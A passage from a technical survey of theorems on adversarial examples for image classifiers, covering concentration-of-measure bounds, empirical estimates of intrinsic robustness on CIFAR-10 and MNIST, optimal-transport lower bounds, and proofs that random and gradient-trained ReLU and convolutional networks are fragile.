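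1. Let S be the part of A that lies at least ε deep, so that every point within ε of a point in S also belongs to A. All the safe images of the class lie in S, so S contains at least 1 − δ of the class.
2. Thicken S by ε in every direction. The result still lies inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the nth root of the thickened set's volume is at least the nth root of S's volume plus ε times the nth root of the unit ball's volume.
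3. A lies inside the unit ball, so putting A's volume in place of the ball's only weakens the inequality. This gives Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(S)^(1/n) + ε · Vol(A)^(1/n), which rearranges to

Vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) · Vol(A).

If the K classes are equally common, the argument works for every class, with Kδ in place of δ.

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.018, roughly the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget divided by the length of a CIFAR-10 image, S fills at most about 10⁻²⁴ of A. This is a mild demand on the data, because shrinking a ball's radius by 1.8 percent reduces its volume by the same factor. Pal and colleagues also assume that no allowed change moves an image out of the unit ball. All the data therefore lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which fills at most exp(−nε) of the unit ball. The theorem shows that the same factor also applies within the region that has the class's own label. Localization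 to this degree is necessary for robustness but is little evidence of it.

It is not sufficient either, since all the classes could lie in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class k has a set S_k containing at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust risk of at most δ + γ at budget ε, where robust risk is the share of images it misclassifies either as they are or after an allowed change. This classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k and not within ε of any other class's set. Take an image in S_k that is more than 2ε from all the other sets. A change of length at most ε leaves it within ε of S_k and, by the triangle inequality, more than ε from the others, so its label stays k.

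This second proof depends only on the gap between the sets, not on volume. In ordinary space, a gap of ε is not enough, although Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might need only that. If two images of different classes are 1.5ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, so any label it receives is wrong for one of them.

Their example on the sphere shows how the earlier guarantee fails. Class 1 occupies a small cap, the points within 0.1 of a fixed point P, measured along the surface. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. At distance r from P, the density of class 1 is proportional to 1/sinⁿ⁻²(r). The ring of points at that distance has a size proportional to sinⁿ⁻²(r), so the two factors cancel, and every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. The density is unbounded at P, so V_c is infinite and the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues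 is vacuous for this class at every budget.

A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the classes perfectly. At a budget of 0.01, a tenth of class 1 can be pushed across the cut. Almost none of class 2 can, because nearly all of it lies near the equator, about 1.5 away. If both classes are equally common, about 5 percent of all inputs are vulnerable. At a budget of 0.1, all of class 1 is vulnerable, so the classifier is robust only for budgets well below that.

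Pal and colleagues also describe a version in which class 2 is concentrated in the same way around the point opposite P, reaching as far as the equator. With a decision boundary along the equator, a perturbation budget of 0.1 leaves all of class 1 safe and only about 6 percent of class 2 vulnerable. By contrast, the same budget leaves at most about one input in a million safe when a class is spread evenly over a tenth of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions.

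### How small a volume image classes fill

The cube theorem depends on the peak density U_c, which must be at least 1/V for a class that fills a volume V. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated V for the classes of three image collections. VegSeed contains photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 covers 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB contains pictures from ten image generators, and the task is to name the generator that made each picture.

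For each class, they found the principal axes, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They measured how far the images extend along each axis and multiplied the n lengths together. The product, V, is the volume of a box that contains all the images in the class, and they express it as λ, where V = exp(−λn).

The box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. A 96×96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions, but VegSeed has only 300 images per class. The researchers therefore made 100 altered copies of each VegSeed image, using operations such as flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and JPEG compression. They used the same approach to bring every class in the three collections to at least 30,000 images.

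The average λ over the VegSeed classes rose with image size, from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 1.34 at 48×48, 1.82 at 64×64 and 2.91 at 96×96. Between the smallest and largest sizes, it rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. A λ of 0.80 corresponds to a box whose sides have a geometric mean of 0.45, and a λ of 2.91 to a box whose sides have a geometric mean of 0.054, compared with 1 for the cube.

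Putting U_c = exp(λn) into the cube theorem gives a vulnerable share of at least

1 − exp(λn − πε²)/(2πε).

At 32×32 pixels, λn is 0.80 × 3,072 ≈ 2,458, so the bound guarantees nothing until πε² comes close to that number, at an allowed ℓ2 change of about 28. That is more than the typical distance between two images of pure random noise, √(3,072/6) ≈ 22.6. At 96×96, the bound guarantees nothing until the allowed change is about 160, and the two most distant corners of the cube are only 166 apart. U_c may also be higher than 1/V, because a class may be much denser in some places than in others, and this would weaken the bound further.

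One weakness of the volume estimates is that they depend heavily on artificially altered copies of the images. The 300 originals vary in at most 299 independent directions, out of 3,072 at 32×32 pixels, so in most directions the width of the box reflects the alterations and not the natural variety of seeds. If real seeds vary more in those directions than the copies do, the true volume is larger and λ is smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge that they use the copies as a numerical device and not as a faithful sample of the class.

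Part of the rise with resolution may also come from having too few images. Principal axes fitted to 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions make the narrowest sides of the box too narrow. For independent normal data, a standard random-matrix formula gives a resulting excess in λ of about 0.39 at 96×96 and 0.03 at 32×32. An effect of that size would explain roughly a sixth of the rise in λ from 0.80 to 2.91.

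The box shape introduces an error in the other direction, because a box with n sides has many corners that the images never reach. Random noise that fills the whole 32×32 cube shows how large this error can be. The cube has a volume of 1, so λ should be 0. Along a principal axis, the noise is nearly normal with a standard deviation of 0.29, and 30,000 samples extend over about 2.4, so the method would report a λ of about −0.85. If image classes fill their boxes just as poorly, their true λ is well above the reported values.

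None of these errors is large enough to make the cube theorem informative at the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For the theorem to exclude anything at that budget, U_c would have to be below 6.9, which requires a λ below about 0.0006, and the measured λ is more than a thousand times that. Even if every side of the VegSeed box were twice as long, λ would be 0.11 and the bound would still be vacuous for ℓ2 changes up to about 10.

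But a small volume does not show that a robust classifier exists. Most of the localization in these collections is common to all their images. At 96×96, λ is 2.31 for the whole of VegSeed and 2.91 for its average class; for ResynthDB, the values are 2.46 and 2.70. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so images of every class fall within the same small part of the cube.

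Enlarging images by copying pixels is an extreme case of localization. The enlarged images have zero volume in their new cube, so λ is infinite, yet Shafahi and colleagues proved that the least vulnerability any classifier can achieve stays the same relative to image size. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues also have zero volume, and every imperfect classifier on them has errors close to most inputs. Localization therefore keeps the cube theorem from guaranteeing vulnerability, but it doesn't rule out the theorems that need only concentration of measure. Testing whether real images meet the conditions of those theorems requires measuring how fast sets of real images expand.

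### Estimating concentration from samples

The intrinsic robustness of a distribution is the best robustness that any classifier with an error rate of at least α could have on it. Under the error region definition, the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, or can be made to get wrong, are exactly the ε-expansion of its error region. Adversarial risk is the probability of this expansion. Any set with probability at least α can be the error region of some classifier, so the lowest possible adversarial risk is the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of such a set can have. Intrinsic robustness is 1 minus that risk.

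In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) aimed to estimate this quantity from a finite sample of images. The search has to use simple sets and then check them on held-out images. If any set were allowed, the search could choose tiny balls around 5 percent of the sampled images. That set would contain 5 percent of the sample, and a small expansion would take in no other sampled image, whatever the underlying distribution was.

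For ℓ∞ changes, Mahloujifar and colleagues searched among error regions that consist of everything outside T hyperrectangles (boxes with sides parallel to the pixel axes). They reasoned that an error region expands slowly if it avoids places where images lie close together. Their program ranked the training images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, grouped the most tightly packed ones into T clusters, and put a box around each cluster. It adjusted the number of images to cover until at least a share α of the sample lay outside the boxes. For ℓ2 changes, they used unions of balls.

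They prove that the smallest expansion found in such a family converges to the true one if T and the number of images grow together in the right proportion. The proof assumes that the program finds the set in the family that expands least, which their program might not do. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the chosen region expanded to cover 13.7 percent of the training images but 18.1 percent of the test images, so it partly overfitted the training images.

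Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space is the set of images for which a weighted sum of the pixel values lies on one side of a cutoff. For normal distributions with independent, equally variable coordinates, they prove that a half-space defined by a single coordinate expands least under ℓ∞ changes. An exact formula gives the distance from any image to a half-space, which makes its expansion easy to measure. The search takes its weights from the principal axes of the training images, with their entries raised to various powers. For each set of weights, it chooses the cutoff so that a share α of the images lies on one side. Of the resulting half-spaces, it keeps the one whose expansion contains the fewest images.

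They first tested both methods on a problem with a known answer, using 30,000 samples from a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions and an ℓ∞ budget of 1. Of all regions containing half the distribution, the one that expands least grows to 84.13 percent. The half-space search found a region that grows to 84.18 percent, while the earlier method, which uses boxes, found none that stays below 100 percent. For regions containing 5 percent, the true minimum is 25.95 percent. The half-spaces gave 26.37 percent and the boxes 89.75 percent. The box method could therefore overstate the least possible risk by a wide margin.

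It did so on images too. The table gives the share of test images that lie in the best region found or within the perturbation budget of that region. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Required error rate α | ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial risk, boxes | Adversarial risk, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
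| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4/255 | 13.66% | 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.1 | 11.56% | 6.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.17% | 5.56% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimated minimum adversarial risk fell from 18.1 percent to 6.3 percent. It cannot fall much further, because a region that contains 5 percent of the images cannot expand to contain less than 5 percent. Mahloujifar and colleagues had found similarly low figures for ℓ2 changes. At a budget of 0.49, close to the leaderboard's 0.5, a union of five balls containing 5.14 percent of CIFAR-10 test images expanded to contain only 5.83 percent.

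Average brightness gives a rough idea of why half-spaces do so well. Suppose a classifier errs only on the brightest 5 percent of pictures. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 raises a picture's average brightness by at most 0.031, so an attacker can succeed only with pictures already within 0.031 of the cutoff. For 32×32 images of random noise, average brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so a change of this size can push all but about one in 100,000 over the cutoff. Photographs vary much more, from night scenes to snowfields, so only a small share of them falls in any band 0.031 wide.

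Neither group tested images larger than 32×32 pixels, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider a serious limitation of such measurements. But the brightness example suggests that the result should carry over to larger images. A given ℓ∞ change shifts average brightness by the same amount at any resolution, while an ℓ2 change of length ε shifts it by at most ε/√n, which shrinks as images grow.

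### What such an estimate proves

Apart from sampling error, the least possible risk is no higher than the expansion of any region the search finds. With 30,000 test images, the standard error of the 6.28 percent figure is about 0.14 percentage points. So for the distribution behind CIFAR-10 there exists, at least mathematically, a classifier that is wrong on about 5 percent of images and vulnerable at 8/255 on barely more. It gives the true label everywhere outside the half-space and a wrong one inside. This refutes the data claim for this distribution and perturbation budget under the error region definition.

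Nobody can build this classifier, because it uses the true label of every image. Prescott and colleagues say that it may not be learnable, and Mahloujifar and colleagues stress that they looked for a robust error region, not a classifier. The search also ignores the labels. We have no particular reason to expect a network trained on photographs to make all its mistakes on the brightest ones. Its errors are more likely to be scattered, and a scattered region may expand much faster than a half-space containing the same share of images.

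The estimates therefore limit how much the data alone can explain. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared theirs with the error rates of networks that others had adversarially trained, meaning trained on inputs perturbed to fool them. They set α close to each network's error rate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network failed on 52.96 percent of images under attack, against an estimated minimum of 29.21 percent. On MNIST at 0.3, the figures were 10.70 and 8.28 percent, and they concluded that the MNIST network was close to the intrinsic limit. The half-space search found a region with nearly the same error rate that expands to only 1.75 percent, which overturned that conclusion.

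Newer networks have closed part of the gap on CIFAR-10. The top leaderboard network of 2021 misclassified 7.8 percent of unaltered images and about 33 percent under attack. A half-space containing 5.2 percent of the images contains 6.3 percent after expansion, so the concentration of the data still accounts for very little of the network's extra errors under attack.

### How far apart the classes lie

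Under the corrupted instance definition, even a perfect classifier is vulnerable where two classes lie close together. These estimates leave out that vulnerability because they use the error region definition.

If two images from different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each by up to ε can turn both into the same image, and the classifier must get one of them wrong. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this fact to calculate the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve under attack. For two classes of N images each, it is M/(2N), where M is the largest number of such pairs that can be formed without using any image twice. With 1,000 images per class and M = 100, the minimum is 5 percent.

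For continuous distributions, optimal transport replaces counting pairs. It matches the probability of one class to that of the other so that as little as possible is matched between points more than 2ε apart. If C is the fraction that must still be matched that far apart, and the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error is (1 − C)/2.

The least possible error can be calculated exactly for two normal classes with the same spread. In the simplest case, each coordinate has standard deviation 1 and the centres are 6 apart. The least error is then 0.13 percent without an attack, 2.3 percent at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 16 percent at a budget of 2. These figures are the same in any number of dimensions. Each class is as concentrated as any distribution covered by Dohmatob's theorems, but the error under attack depends on how far apart the centres are compared with the budget.

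Bhagoji and colleagues compared this minimum with the errors of networks trained for robustness on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap widened as the perturbation budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Prescott and colleagues report that for ℓ∞ changes the calculated bound is close to zero and so uninformative. A bound near zero means that hardly any of the sampled images from the two classes can be paired within 2ε, which would be encouraging for robustness if the sample represented the distribution well.

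In high dimensions, the minimum error calculated from a sample may be far below the true minimum for the distribution. Suppose two "classes" both consist of pure random noise in 32×32 colour images. Their distributions are identical, so no classifier can do better than 50 percent, even without an attack. But among 5,000 samples from each class, the closest pair is typically about 21 apart in ℓ2 distance, so the calculated minimum error is zero for every attack budget below about 10. A positive bound from a sample is more trustworthy than a zero because, on average, the best classifier for a sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the whole distribution does.

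*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) addresses this problem for classes 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, using 5,000 random images per class for the last three. The paper warns that a minimum error of zero at large budgets may not hold for the true distribution, since no classifier can be expected to be perfectly robust to very strong changes. It therefore also replaces each image with a narrow normal distribution centred on it and calculates a bound for the resulting mixture. This gives positive minimum errors at larger budgets, but they depend on the assumed width of the normal distributions as well as on the images.

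Pal and colleagues measured separation on the CIFAR-10 test set. They ranked the images by distance to their nearest neighbour, kept the most isolated ones, and recorded how far apart these were and what share of each class remained. By their theorem, each such selection yields a robust classifier for the test set. They note that the result holds only for those images, not for the distribution they came from, and random noise would also pass this test.

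For the distribution itself, Pal and colleagues rely on how people label pictures, arguing that a change with a small ℓ2 norm is unlikely to turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat. Some images have no clear label, such as a badly written 5 that might be a 6, and some errors on these are unavoidable. If the remaining images are separated in this way, a robust classifier exists, but it may be very hard to find. They suggest that the sets of dog and cat pictures may have such complicated shapes that a trained network learns only an approximation, good enough for ordinary images but not for altered ones.

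## Theorems about networks with random weights

Even if a robust classifier for photographs exists, the networks that people build could still be fragile for reasons specific to those networks. The theorems behind this network claim assume that the weights are independent random numbers, as they are before training starts, and they require no assumption about how images are distributed.

### A linear classifier with random weights

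A linear classifier multiplies each of the d pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Write f(x) = w·x for this sum. The classifier gives one label if f(x) is positive and the other if it is negative, so its decision boundary is the flat surface through the origin where f(x) = 0. The distance from x to that surface is

|w·x|/‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between x and w.

If the weights are independent normal variables with mean zero, w is equally likely to point in any direction. cos θ then behaves like one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere, and its typical size is 1/√d. The boundary therefore lies about ‖x‖/√d away from any input chosen before the weights are drawn. For a 32×32 colour image, with d = 3,072, this distance is about 1.8 percent of the input's length, and it is at most 3.5 percent in 95 percent of draws of the weights.

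The best ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, down where the weight has the same sign as f(x) and up everywhere else. This changes f by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so the smallest ε that flips the label is |w·x| / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|). For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, this threshold is typically 0.011, or about three of the 255 grey steps. An attack at the leaderboard's limit of 8/255 flips the label in 99.4 percent of draws, provided no pixel value leaves its range. At 224×224 pixels, a change of less than half a grey step is typically enough.

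In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If the average size of a weight is m, changing every pixel value by ε can move the output by εmd, which grows with the number of pixels d even when ε stays the same. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. They tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the network's slope in that pixel.

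Linearity alone does not make a classifier fragile, though. A linear classifier can give every pixel the same weight and separate pictures with an average brightness above 0.5 from darker ones. A 32×32 colour picture with an average brightness of 0.7 is then 11 away from the boundary in ℓ2 and 51 grey steps away in ℓ∞. Random weights are unrelated to the picture, so the terms of w·x mostly cancel and their sum grows only as √d. The attacker's changes all push the sum in the same direction, so their effect grows as d.

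### Three facts about a deep network

A deep network with two labels also has an output f(x) whose sign decides the label. Its gradient ∇f(x) is the list of d slopes that give the rate at which the output changes with each pixel value. If these slopes were the same everywhere, the distance to the boundary would be |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, as for a linear classifier. For random convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, Daniely and Mehalel show that the slopes change little enough. They prove three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability for constants a and C:

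1. The output is small: |f(x)| ≤ a.
2. The gradient is not: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby: at every point within 2a/C of x, it differs from ∇f(x) by at most C/3 in length.

Suppose f(x) is positive. By the second and third lemmas, the gradient has length at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 everywhere within 2a/C of x. A path that always runs in the steepest downhill direction therefore lowers the output by at least 2C/3 per unit of length. Over a length of 2a/C, the output falls by at least

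2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3.

The value of f started at a or below, so it ends at −a/3 or below, and the label has flipped. A single straight step of length 2a/‖∇f(x)‖ also flips the label, because the slope along it never drops below two thirds of its initial value. Neither a nor C depends on the number of pixels, while ‖x‖ grows as √d, so the step is on the order of ‖x‖/√d.

The first lemma holds because the usual scaling of random weights keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer, and the output is a sum of many terms that mostly cancel. For the second, Daniely and Mehalel show that each layer passes on at least a fixed share of a small change. The third holds because each unit in a large network contributes very little to the output, so small shifts in many units hardly alter the gradient. To make this precise, they bound how much a convolutional layer can stretch its input, using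 the fact that such a layer handles each spatial frequency separately.

Fully connected ReLU networks resemble the linear case even more closely. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network's output f(x) is exactly ∇f(x)·x. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, show that for random weights this gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. The estimate |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ therefore has the same distribution as the distance from x to the decision boundary of a random linear classifier, whatever the network's depth.

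The proof must still show that the gradient stays steady. With ReLU units, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but few units switch over such a short distance. A change of 1.8 percent of the input's length turns the input by at most about 0.018 radians. A change chosen without looking at the weights switches a given unit in the first layer with a probability of at most 0.018/π, or 0.6 percent. The attacker does look at the weights, so the proofs must cover every direction at once, and most of the work goes into this step.

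### Fewer conditions on width and architecture

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) started this line of theorems. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* had already shown that changing a few pixel values can fool a ReLU network, but it did not limit the size of each change. Daniely and Schacham point out that even for a linear classifier on d-dimensional inputs with values between −1 and 1, one value may have to change by about √d, which takes it far outside the valid range. They therefore bounded the ℓ² length of the perturbation.

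In their networks, each layer's width is a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's. Under that condition, they only need to show that the gradient's length stays above a constant near x, even if its direction changes. It does, because a short move from x switches off few of the strongly active units, and the rest are enough to keep the gradient long. Since the direction may change, the attacker follows the gradient in many small steps.

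Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for networks with one hidden layer that is wider than the input. The output may vary in complicated ways over distances comparable to √d, the length of their inputs, but it is essentially linear over much shorter distances. They regard this as a theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation. With ReLU units, a step in a direction that does not depend on the input also works, so one perturbation, added or subtracted, can fool the network on many inputs.

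Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. That left open whether extremely wide networks are safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out by removing the upper limit on width. Their proof uses the fact that the first layer depends on x only through the sums w·x, one for each unit. Fixing those sums leaves the parts of the weights perpendicular to x as random as before. They could therefore work out how the output changes in the gradient direction without having to show that the network is nearly linear in every direction.

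Proofs for convolutional networks took longer because these networks reuse the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses isoperimetry instead of gradients. Rotating the values at each position of the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer, so drawing new weights is like randomly rotating the input. If the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) is odd, reversing the input's sign reverses the output's sign. The output is therefore positive for half of the rotations and negative for the other half, and by isoperimetry nearly every rotation is close to both halves. This proves that an adversarial example exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

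Daniely's guaranteed distance also depends on the number of channels, the separate values at each position, and a colour photograph has only three. Daniely and Mehalel replaced the number of channels in that formula with the total number of input values and showed that one gradient step finds the adversarial example. But their result requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and a number of channels that does not grow much from layer to layer.

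In the table, d is the total number of input values, and "fixed" depth means the number of layers does not grow with d.

| Theorem | Architecture | Depth | Width | Activation | Distance | Do gradient steps find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected | Fixed | Each layer a vanishing share of the one before | ReLU | ‖x‖/√d times a logarithmic factor | Yes, many small steps |
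| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected | One hidden layer | Smooth: less than exponential in d; ReLU: from about d·log²d to exp(d^0.24) | Smooth or ReLU | Order ‖x‖/√d | Yes, one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected | Fixed | No layer exponentially wider than another | ReLU | Order ‖x‖/√d | Yes, one step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | Fixed | No upper limit | Almost any | Barely more than order ‖x‖/√d | Yes, one step |
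| Daniely, first theorem | Convolutional first layer, then any layers | Any | Any | Odd | At most order ‖x‖/√(input channels) | Not shown |
| Daniely, second theorem | Convolutional | Fixed | Channels grow faster than log d | ReLU | As above, times a logarithmic factor | Not shown |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, with a fully connected last layer | Fixed | Channels grow little between layers | Smooth | Order ‖x‖/√d for typical inputs | Yes, one step |

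### Very deep networks

Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network with at least d³ very wide layers, where d is the number of input values, has almost the same output for every input of length 1, with probability at least 0.9. For a 32×32 colour image, d³ is about 29 billion. Each layer reduces the angle between different inputs. By the formula they use, two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after the first layer and about 60 after the second.

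Like the program that always answers "cat", such a network has no adversarial examples because it gives nearly every input the same label. Montanari and Wu note that its robustness depends on this imbalance. If each label covers a fair share of the sphere, isoperimetry implies that most inputs are close to the decision boundary, whatever the network's depth. A single gradient step might still fail to cross the boundary, because the output becomes rougher as layers are added.

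### What the theorems guarantee at the size of a real image

Most of these results describe how the distance shrinks as inputs grow, but don't give a useful number for a particular image. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer and C = 1, a network with more than a handful of units meets this condition only if its narrowest layer has over 10^780 units.

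Daniely and Mehalel's constants have a similar effect. For a single convolutional layer whose activation has a slope of at most 1, their proof allows for a step of length 14,700 or more, but an image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 has a Euclidean norm of at most about 55. At 32×32 positions, their gradient bound also requires more than 2,000 channels in every layer, including the input.

Daniely's first theorem gives a usable figure for fully connected networks. With probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32), the network's output at x is zero or changes sign at some input within τ‖x‖/√(d − 2) of x. For d = 3,072 and a probability of 95 percent, that distance is 20 percent of the input's length, compared with 3.5 percent for the random linear classifier. For a convolutional network on images with four channels, the same formula gives at least 3.8 times the input's length. This is uninformative,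 because −x always reverses the sign of an odd network's output and is only twice the input's length away.

Results proved with such large constants may still hold for small networks. Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one to six hidden layers, using 100 draws of the weights and 100 inputs for each. With one hidden layer and both d and the width above 50, a step along the gradient flipped every label. At d = 50 their search allowed steps longer than the input, so that result alone is weak evidence. The average step needed stayed about the same as d grew, while the length of the inputs grew as √d, and this is stronger evidence.

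### What "most networks" means

In these theorems, "most" refers to draws of the weights, such as 95 percent of them, for an input chosen beforehand. Someone who sees the weights first can choose an input far from the decision boundary. For a random linear classifier with weights w, the input x = w lies at a distance from the boundary equal to its own length, the maximum for an input of that length.

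Training also selects weights that random draws would hardly ever produce. The chance that a random weight vector in 3,072 dimensions points within 60 degrees of the brightness direction, in which all weights are equal, is below 1 in 10^190. A linear classifier trained to tell bright pictures from dark ones can easily end up with weights within that angle. So a theorem about 95 percent of random networks, or even about all but one in 10^100 of them, does not limit what a trained network can do.

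A random network has also learned nothing, so a changed label isn't necessarily an error. If the two labels are equally common, the network is right about half the time by chance. The short step makes those correct answers wrong, but it also makes the wrong answers correct.

Daniely and Schacham defend the approach on other grounds, pointing out that their result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They consider these distributions the interesting ones, because people recognize pictures without being fooled by adversarial examples.

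### From random to trained weights

One of Daniely and Schacham's theorems involves no randomness, so it applies to any trained network that meets its conditions. No weight matrix may stretch a vector by more than a constant factor. Any fixed share of a matrix's columns must be enough to produce outputs in every direction without very large inputs. For the given image, a fixed share of the units in every layer must be clearly active, and |f(x)| must be at most ‖x‖√(ln d/d). If these conditions hold and d is large enough, a short path along the gradient flips the label. A large trained network that resists changes of that length must break at least one of the conditions. The limit on |f(x)| is an obvious candidate, since training pushes outputs away from zero.

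Daniely's theorem for odd activations requires only the first layer to be random, but the other layers must be independent of it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a network whose later layers were trained on the outputs of a random first layer, even if the first layer never changes.

The argument from the three lemmas still works if training changes the network only a little. Suppose training changes the gradient by at most C/6 everywhere within 2a/C of x, and the new output at x is still no larger than a. The slope along the original gradient then stays at or above C − C/3 − C/6 = C/2, so the label still flips within a distance of twice the new output divided by C.

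Training a linear classifier can fit the data without removing the initial fragility. Suppose the training set has 30 images with 3,072 values each, all perpendicular to one another and of length √3,072, with labels +1 and −1. The weight vector w starts as a random vector of length 1. Gradient descent on the squared error only adds multiples of the training images to w, so the part of w perpendicular to all 30 images keeps its random starting value. Once the outputs match the labels exactly, w still has length about 1, and each training image lies about 1 from the boundary, or 1.8 percent of the image's length. If the weights start at zero instead, the same training puts the images about 10 from the boundary, or 18 percent of their length.

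Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour that deep ReLU networks have with random initial weights. Later proofs for trained two-layer networks rely on how training works rather than on typical random weights.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images so that ‖x‖/√d = 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, where one unit is 3.6 percent of the image's norm. The theorem gives distances of this order for random weights, but they did not report whether the trained weights met its conditions, so the agreement may have another cause.

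## Theorems about training when a robust network exists

The theorems about random weights describe a network before training. Other theorems concern training on data for which a robust classifier exists. Some show that gradient training still produces a fragile network. Others show that robustness can require more parameters, examples or computing time than ordinary accuracy does.

### Small weights and fragile networks

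Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network's output N(x) is the sum of v_j ReLU(w_j·x + b_j) over all hidden units j, where v_j is the unit's output weight. Their theorem covers gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, with a loss that shrinks exponentially as the correct outputs grow. Because such a loss never reaches zero, the weights keep growing after every training image has the right label, but their proportions converge.

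Lyu and Li, in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), and later Ji and Telgarsky proved that, up to a common scale, the weights approach a point that meets the first-order (KKT) conditions of a problem called margin maximization. The problem is to minimize the sum of all squared weights and biases while keeping y_i·N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training image x_i with label y_i = ±1. The limit need not be the true minimum.

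Among linear classifiers with output 1 at x, the one with the shortest weight vector w is the most robust at x, because its decision boundary is farthest away. For a network with a hidden layer, small weights guarantee only a minimum distance to the boundary. If the squared weights sum to S and the output at x is 1, the boundary is at least 2/S away, but it may be much farther.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with d training images, where image i has the value √d in position i and 0 everywhere else. Half of the images have label +1 and half −1. A robust network has one hidden unit per image, with w_i = 2x_i/d, bias −1 and output weight y_i. Each unit computes 1 on its own image and −1 on every other. A change shorter than √d/2 can't switch off an image's own unit or switch on another. For d = 3,072, this limit is 27.7, half the length of the image.

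Halving the weights w_i and setting the biases to zero keeps the outputs on the training images the same, but each image now puts every other unit exactly at its threshold. A change of length 2.8, spread over the units of the opposite class, turns an output of +1 into −1.

The fragile network has much smaller weights. Splitting each unit's scale evenly between the two layers leaves the outputs unchanged, and the squared weights then sum to about 6,148 in the robust network and 111 in the fragile one. Merging the units of each class into a single unit lowers the sum to 2.8 and puts the boundary at a distance of 1 from every image. The guaranteed distance 2/S, where S is the sum of squared weights, is 0.7 for this merged network but only 0.0003 for the robust network, although the robust network's true distance is 27.7.

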